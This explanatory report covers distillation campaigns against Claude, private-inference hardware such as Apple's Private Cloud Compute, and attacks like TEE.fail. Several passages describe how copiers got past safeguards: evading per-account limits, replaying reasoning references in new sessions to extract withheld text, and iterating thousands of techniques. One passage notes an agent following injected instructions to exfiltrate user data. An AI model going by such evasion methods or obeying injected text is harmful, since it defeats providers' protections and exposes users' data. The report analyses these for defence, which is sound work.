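In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model on its answers. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation needs only the teacher's ordinary answers, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it.

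In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

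MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges and DeepSeek only about 150,000, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek worked examples to train on. It also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use the grades to reward a model during training.

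According to Anthropic's September report, the resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A business whose key is stolen may therefore pay to train someone else's model.

### Why a limit per account misses it

If the 16 million exchanges had been spread evenly over the accounts, each account would have made fewer than 700:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667

The traffic was spread evenly across 24,000 accounts, and a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have stopped none of it. A developer with a busy coding agent could legitimately make as many exchanges as one of these accounts did. Together, though, the accounts made enough exchanges to train a model.

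The average hides some heavy users. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 exchanges per account on average, so a limit might have caught many of them. Anthropic didn't say how long the three campaigns lasted, but dates are available for later cases. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba ran another campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026. The rest of the table comes from Anthropic's own reports.

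| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 in total, or 6 a day |

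An account that makes 6 or even 26 exchanges a day looks like any other customer's. A strict daily limit might have slowed Alibaba at its peak, but it would also have interrupted honest customers whose agents work all day.

A provider can see much more by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. One typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless unless the provider sees tens of thousands of variations arriving from hundreds of accounts. Closing the accounts only partly solves the problem. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so acting against the resellers that supply them all may be more effective.

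### What the accused companies said

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations in February. The White House made a similar charge in an April memo, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) supported the accusations in a joint advisory. They named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of how these companies develop models.

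Large-scale copying probably took place, since Anthropic gives specific numbers and says that other companies saw the same behaviour on their platforms. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The agencies' advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", although both came out later.

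The evidence is weaker on how much the copying helped. The number of exchanges shows that the companies collected Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how much of their models' ability came from those answers. The White House memo said that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

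People also disagree about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins (Fortune, 2026). Creating accounts with false names and stolen cards is fraud, however the model's answers are used. It is harder to say whether a paying customer may train a model on answers it bought, and that depends mostly on the terms of the contract.

### Making copying more expensive

Identity checks make each false account harder to get. Someone who wants *N* exchanges from a service with a limit of *L* per account has to pay for *N* / *L* accounts:

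cost of accounts = (*N* / *L*) × price of one account

If each account is limited to 1,000 exchanges, an attacker who wants 16 million needs 16,000 accounts. At $1 each, they cost $16,000, which is trivial for an AI company. If identity checks raise the price to $50, they cost $800,000. A large company can still afford that, but checks and limits together work much better than limits alone. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had used most. Stricter checks also keep out some honest people, such as those without the right documents, and they don't stop an attacker from using a key stolen from someone who has passed them.

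Providers can also withhold the most useful part of the output. Claude's API returns a reference to the model's full reasoning instead of the text, so that later requests can still use the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Like the adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences, this suggests that a protection that relies on the model refusing won't last long against someone who can keep trying. Withholding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached an answer.

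The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This risks harming honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 24,000 false ones, and its detector catches 90% of the false accounts but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 21,600 false accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the accounts that get worse answers will belong to honest customers. Unlike customers whose accounts are closed, they won't know to complain, even if the altered answer is about a blood test.

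### The cost to privacy

To detect someone copying a model through several accounts, a provider has to examine what its customers send. Microsoft said in its complaint that the Azure OpenAI Service stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and that authorised employees could read any that its software flagged. Customers with sensitive data could apply to opt out.

Anthropic's reports show some of what a provider can learn this way. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also found that Moonshot had been passing its customers' requests to Claude while telling them they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. These requests included working passwords from several Chinese companies, and data from hundreds of surveillance cameras that one user was searching for a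 single person.

Exposing the practice helps those customers, but Anthropic could expose it only because it had examined their requests. Zero data retention (ZDR) makes such investigations harder. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic lists abuse of ZDR among the ways users evade its controls, and argues that providers need to keep some data to detect misuse.

However, a provider could find many coordinated accounts from payment details, timing and token counts, without keeping any text. To find repeated prompts, it could compute a short fingerprint of each prompt as it arrives and store only the fingerprint. Similar prompts would get similar fingerprints, so the fingerprints would still reveal a little about the content, but an intruder could not read a customer's medical history from them.

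## Hardware that hides the prompt from the provider

A provider that stores only fingerprints of its customers' prompts still has to read the prompts to compute the fingerprints. Apple, Google and several smaller companies are trying to remove that access with hardware that should prevent its owner from seeing what it processes. The best-documented example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

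### Protected memory and signed measurements

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the memory of any running program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by encrypting the memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The processor also blocks the machine's own operating system from reading the protected area.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX because it runs a standard operating system. The customer then has to trust that whole operating system, whereas SGX needs only a thin layer of software under the program.

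A distant customer can't see whether a server has this protection, so the hardware provides evidence through remote attestation. It computes a measurement of the software, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single byte. It puts the measurement in a report, usually with a public encryption key, and signs the report with a secret key. The chip maker vouches for that secret key with a certificate. The customer's device checks the signatures, compares the measurement with that of software it trusts, and encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only that software, running on a genuine chip, should be able to decrypt it.

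The report identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. Somebody has to examine the program behind the measurement.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, sets five requirements for the system:

1. Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce the privacy protections, which must not depend on outside components such as the equipment that distributes traffic.
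3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running machine, even during an emergency.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one particular user without attempting to break into the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the machines in service run the same version.

Zero data retention (ZDR) promises cover part of the first requirement. The other four requirements are meant to stop an employee or intruder from breaking that promise.

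### A request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long document. The phone sends the request to PCC as follows:

1. The phone already holds a supply of one-time tokens, which prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests, offers a small group of machines. The phone checks their certificates and compares their signed measurements with a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without detection.
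3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved machines in that group can decrypt it.
4. The request goes through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple receives the request without the address.
5. A gateway checks the one-time token, and one of the machines decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
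6. The machine deletes the data. It also picks a new random key for its disk at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

The tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a number *t* and hides it with a random factor *r*. Apple's public key consists of *e* and *N*, and its secret key is *d*. The phone sends *t* × *rᵉ*, and Apple raises this to the power *d*:

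(*t* × *rᵉ*)^*d* = *t*^*d* × *r* (mod *N*)

The phone divides by *r* and gets *t*^*d*, a valid signature on *t*. When the phone later redeems the token, Apple can check the signature but can't tell which phone requested it.

Encrypting each request for only a small group of machines limits the damage if an attacker takes over one of them. If there were 10,000 machines and each phone encrypted its request for 20, one compromised machine could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. The load balancer can't identify the user, so it can't send a particular person's requests to that machine.

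Apple has up to 90 days to publish the software recorded in a new log entry, so a phone may trust a program that no outsider has examined yet. If the program turned out to spy on users, the log entry would remain as evidence. The log therefore protects users mainly by deterring Apple from running such a program.

### What outsiders found, and the move to Google's data centres

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see whether it follows the published design. It mostly does, but they found faults in how tokens are handled. Apple's servers accepted the same one-time token two to five times. The servers also skipped a signature check on a longer-lived token, which is sent inside the encrypted request to the machine that processes it, although the published source code includes that check. Another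 feature lets the processing machine work out which requests came from the same device.

These faults weaken the limits on use and the separation between requests, but none of them exposes a prompt to Apple's staff. Dittmar and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's software from source code and get the same files, so researchers have to study the compiled programs, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something. Users have no setting that keeps all their requests on the device, and even summarising a short text uses PCC.

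PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. The five requirements stay the same, and Apple devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

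The expansion gives PCC access to more powerful hardware, which Apple wants for complex reasoning and agents. It also adds companies that users have to trust. Apple says it keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, it requires attestation that traces back to at least two independent manufacturers.

### Google's system and rented GPUs

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, has similar aims. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD processors with protected memory connected to Google's AI chips (TPUs). The TPUs did not have a conventional TEE, but Google said the TPU platform had comparable security. Third-party relays hide the user's IP address, and anonymous tokens keep the user's identity separate from the prompt.

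Google's system differs from Apple's mainly in who can check it. The phone verifies the first server, and the servers then verify each other using Google's internal services. Google publishes digests, which are like Apple's measurements, but at launch outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence for the whole system. Google planned to allow this later.

Google paid for an outside review of Private AI Compute. NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025) took ten consultants a total of 100 working days. They found that timing in the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users hides the pattern. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, which also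 relies on AMD processors.

A company that wants to build its own private service can rent NVIDIA GPUs with a confidential mode. The GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and each produces its own attestation report. The company gets the hardware protection but has to supply everything else that Apple and Google designed around it.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute at launch | Rented NVIDIA confidential GPUs |
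|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; from 2026 also Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD processors and Google TPUs | Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Who checks the measurements | The user's device, against a public log | The user's device for the first server, Google's services for the rest | Whoever writes the app, if they choose to |
| What outsiders can inspect | Compiled software and some source code | Digests; hired auditors saw more | Whatever the company publishes |
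| Who hides the user's address | An outside relay | Outside relays | Nobody, unless the company adds a relay |

Large model companies are interested too. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Anthropic has published a paper on two ways to do it, one using AI chips with built-in protection and the other using ordinary AI chips that depend on a protected processor to guard the data sent to them.

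### How much speed it costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on protected Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The main tests on the Intel processors used inputs of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128 tokens. They measured throughput in batches of six prompts and delay with one prompt.

| Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| SGX on one processor | 4.8% to 6.2% |
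| TDX on one processor | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| TDX on two processors | 12.1% to 23.8% |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | 4% to 8% of throughput |

In all the single-processor tests, which varied batch size, input length and number format, throughput fell by less than 10% and delay rose by less than 20%. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from using a virtual machine. Compared with an unprotected virtual machine, TDX added only 3% to 7% overhead.

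Model size matters mostly when the model does not fit on one processor, as with the 70-billion-parameter version. The two processors then have to encrypt everything they send each other, and their software did not place data efficiently. The largest model took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read, while the smaller models stayed well below that.

On the GPU, the loss of speed shrank as batches and inputs grew, probably because fixed overhead, such as encrypting data on its way to the GPU, matters less when each transfer brings more work. A busy service should therefore lose less speed than a quiet one. Even at the largest GPU loss, a company would need only about 9% more GPUs to handle the same traffic (1 / 0.92 ≈ 1.09). That seems affordable for medical or legal work, and speed is no longer a strong argument against protected hardware for models of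 this size. Much larger models that need many GPUs could lose more speed, as the two-processor results suggest.

### Computing on encrypted or disguised data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. Its ciphertexts preserve a mathematical relationship between the hidden numbers, so the provider can, for example, combine the encrypted forms of *a* and *b* into the encrypted form of *a* + *b* without learning either number. But it can be up to 10,000 times slower than normal computation. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 28 hours, compared with about 11 seconds on a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues note that even simple image recognition can take minutes. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation.

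A cheaper idea is to give the provider disguised numbers. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* proposes a system called Talaria, in which a protected machine handles the readable text and ordinary GPUs do the large multiplications. Let *E* be the table of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, and *W* a table of the model's weights. The GPU has to compute *EW* without seeing *E*. The protected machine adds a random mask *M* and sends the sum, and the GPU returns:

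(*E* + *M*)*W* = *EW* + *MW*

The protected machine then subtracts *MW*. It isn't allowed access to *W*, so it sends the GPU a random table *B* in advance and stores the product *BW*. For each new token, it picks a secret table *P* and uses *M* = *PB* as the mask, so it can compute *MW* by multiplying *P* by the stored *BW*.

The answer is identical to the model's normal answer. Known attacks recovered more than 97.5% of tokens from the numbers sent to the GPU without the mask, and 1.34% with it.

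The mask has a weakness, however, at least in the form the paper describes. The provider knows *B*, which has fewer rows than columns, so it can find a table *N* for which *BN* = 0. It can then compute:

(*E* + *M*)*N* = *EN* + *PBN* = *EN*

With the mask gone, the provider has some exact information about the prompt. It also knows how its model represents every token, so it could search for tokens that match it. An attack designed for this mask might therefore recover far more than 1.34%. Adding rows to *B* would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights to the customer. Talaria also doesn't protect against physical tampering with the protected machine.

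### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that uses cheap equipment to read secrets from protected memory. The researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing through (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

They didn't need to break the encryption. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the result depends only on three things:

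ciphertext = *f*(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise a value without decrypting it. Programs that sign messages often process their secret key a few bits at a time and look up a number in a table for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry and worked out the key by watching which entries the program fetched while producing a single signature.

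Earlier versions of SGX, for personal computers, used stronger encryption that avoided this problem. But they could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel weakened the encryption so that SGX could protect as much as a terabyte.

The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and consisted of second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Previous work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. Published estimates of the time needed range from three to about 15 minutes. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before it, worked only on the older DDR4.

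The chip makers don't plan to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

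Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against. Intel and AMD did state in their technical documents that physical attacks are excluded, but a customer who buys protection against the company that owns the server will naturally assume that it covers someone opening the server. Schneier's criticism is more relevant to that customer than the documented exclusion.

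### Why a forged report does more damage

Reading one machine's memory exposes the data on that machine while the equipment is attached. TEE.fail also extracted the Intel key used to authenticate a machine's attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can sign a report for any computer, with any measurement. The attacker can then remove the equipment and run a service on unprotected machines, and customers' devices will encrypt their prompts for those machines.

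Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala's software for running applications in protected virtual machines. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. This let a chat service built on dstack pass NVIDIA's check while its GPU work ran without protection. The Intel key came from a machine with the highest security rating, so customers would have seen no warning.

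Attestation shows which software a machine runs, but not who has physical possession of it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (June 2026), by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares how the large cloud companies handle this. Microsoft's attestation reports include a signature showing that the machine is in its cloud. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no such signature, so someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked the same. Amazon's Nitro system has a signature but doesn't encrypt memory, so the customer still has to trust Amazon.

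Some services now check where a machine is or accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has also designed a way for a machine's operator to sign a statement of ownership. These measures help because outsiders can't easily get into a large, guarded data centre to tamper with its machines, but they don't protect against an attack by the data centre's owner.

Apple's 2024 requirements already assumed that a skilled attacker might get physical access. The company takes high-resolution images of the components, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when machines arrive. TEE.fail targeted Intel and AMD chips, not Apple's. The risk is more direct for PCC in Google's data centres because it uses Intel's TDX. Even there, a forged Intel report alone should not be enough, because of the hardware ledger and the second manufacturer's attestation.

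### What a genuine report leaves open

Approved software can contain mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in the program that starts each PCC machine. An attacker who supplied the machine's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and send the machine's operating data to an outside server. A function meant to check part of the configuration was empty in the published code. Apple awarded $150,000 for the discovery. The researcher found the flaw by running Apple's software in the test environment Apple provides, so the publication requirement worked as intended. However, phones had been accepting the flawed software as approved.

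Software can also load instructions that the measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system read its configuration after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used the configuration to load malicious code, and a customer checking the measurements in the attestation report would have seen nothing unusual. Auditors found the problem before it did any known harm.

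In November 2026, an intruder broke into the private inference provider NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. Memory encryption protects a program's data from outsiders, but not from an attacker who controls the program itself. Six months earlier, *Is private inference real yet?* (amiller, 2026) had rated NEAR AI above some competitors because its software changes were public. Customers could therefore know what software was running, but not whether it contained a flaw that nobody had found.

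The same review found that Phala's own models ran on development versions of its software, which gave the operator remote access. The attestation was accurate because the measurement covered this access, but it would not have protected a customer who checked only that the report was valid.

Side channels also remain. An eavesdropper can still study the sizes and timing of encrypted answers, and customers who share a cache inside the TEE can still probe it. A model in a TEE also follows instructions hidden in a document as readily as any other model, and an agent that follows them can send the user's data out through a tool it is allowed to use.

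### When the request moves on

Attestation covers particular machines, so it doesn't protect a prompt that one of them forwards in readable form to an unprotected service. In *Private Inference*, on its own site, Phala promises that prompts stay between the customer and a verified machine, but says that requests for some models go through other confidential providers. This routing can be safe if the customer's software verifies the machine that finally runs the model, or if each machine verifies the next and the customer can check that it does.

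According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after Moore's canary test, even though it offers only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter didn't say in its notice how any prompts leaked, so the removal doesn't establish that Phala forwarded prompts outside the protected area or that its hardware failed. It does show that a TEE label wasn't enough to satisfy OpenRouter after it investigated.

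An earlier incident at Phala has a clearer cause. Phala's *Security Incident Notice* (2026) says that the company's code looked up machines by their identification numbers without checking who owned them, which let an outsider begin changing other customers' protected machines through the management interface on 31 May. A script that the attacker added may have read passwords after the machines had decrypted them. A customer noticed before Phala's own monitoring did, and the company fixed the fault about 17 hours after the first known attack. Machines that used a public blockchain record to control the release of their keys were not affected.

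The management system let a stranger change what ran inside the protected machine, so no one had to break the memory encryption. The same kind of mistake exposed chats in badly configured databases.

### Whether it solves the problem of untrustworthy providers

Protected hardware addresses some of the failures in the earlier cases. If the user's device encrypts a prompt for a verified machine, a router or reseller can't read it, and a curious employee can't look it up in a log. A court can't obtain text that the system never kept. Complying with an order to start recording would require new software, and in Apple's system that software would have to appear in the public log before any phone would send a prompt to a machine running it.

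The protection is weakest against the operators customers have most reason to distrust. An anonymous reseller with a server at home can attach an interposer without anyone noticing, while a large cloud company is much less likely to do so. TEE.fail makes it unwise to rely on a TEE from an unknown operator unless something else proves where the machine is. The hardware is still useful with a known operator, because it stops casual snooping and makes deliberate theft require more people and leave more traces.

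Customers still have to trust the chip maker's keys, the people who wrote and reviewed the software, and the app that checks the attestation. Few people can check any of this themselves. Apple's approach works for ordinary users because the phone checks automatically, but Apple also writes the phone's software, so a dishonest Apple could change the check.

A health app that only rents confidential GPUs would give the woman with the blood test little privacy. The GPUs would hide her photograph from the cloud company, but the app maker's server would still receive it in readable form. To prevent that, the app on her phone would have to verify the protected machine and then encrypt the photograph for it. The health app couldn't use PCC instead because, according to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple offered outside developers no interface to it.

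### Catching misuse without reading prompts

A provider that can't read prompts can't check them for fraud, attack code or attempts to copy its model. Apple could accept this fairly easily at first, because PCC handled narrow tasks such as summarising text and drafting replies. But Dittmar and colleagues built a working chatbot on PCC by changing a Mac's security settings. A general assistant or an agent that can hack would be a more attractive target for misuse.

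Some abuse controls don't require reading the prompt. Apple limits how many one-time tokens a device receives and can block a device's longer-lived token. Each encrypted request includes the longer-lived token so that Apple can act against abuse later, although Apple says it doesn't yet use the token this way. The faults that Dittmar and colleagues found would undermine both controls. If a one-time token works five times, a limit of 100 requests becomes 500. A blocked device might get through by altering its longer-lived token, because nobody checks that token's signature.

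The provider can also run a filter inside the protected machine. The filter can read the prompt and refuse harmful requests without sending any data out. Its code would be part of the measured software, so researchers could confirm that it doesn't report anything. But the provider couldn't see what the filter missed or wrongly refused, which would make it hard to improve. If the filter instead sent warnings to the provider, an innocent user's private question could trigger one, and the system would no longer keep everything secret.

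Anonymous tokens make it harder to stop someone from copying a model through thousands of accounts, because they are designed to prevent the provider from linking prompts to accounts and comparing prompts across accounts. Fingerprints of prompts would restore some of that ability, but they would let information about the prompts leave the protected machine. A provider could reasonably offer full privacy for weaker models and everyday tasks while keeping some monitoring for its most dangerous capabilities, as long as it tells users which they are getting.
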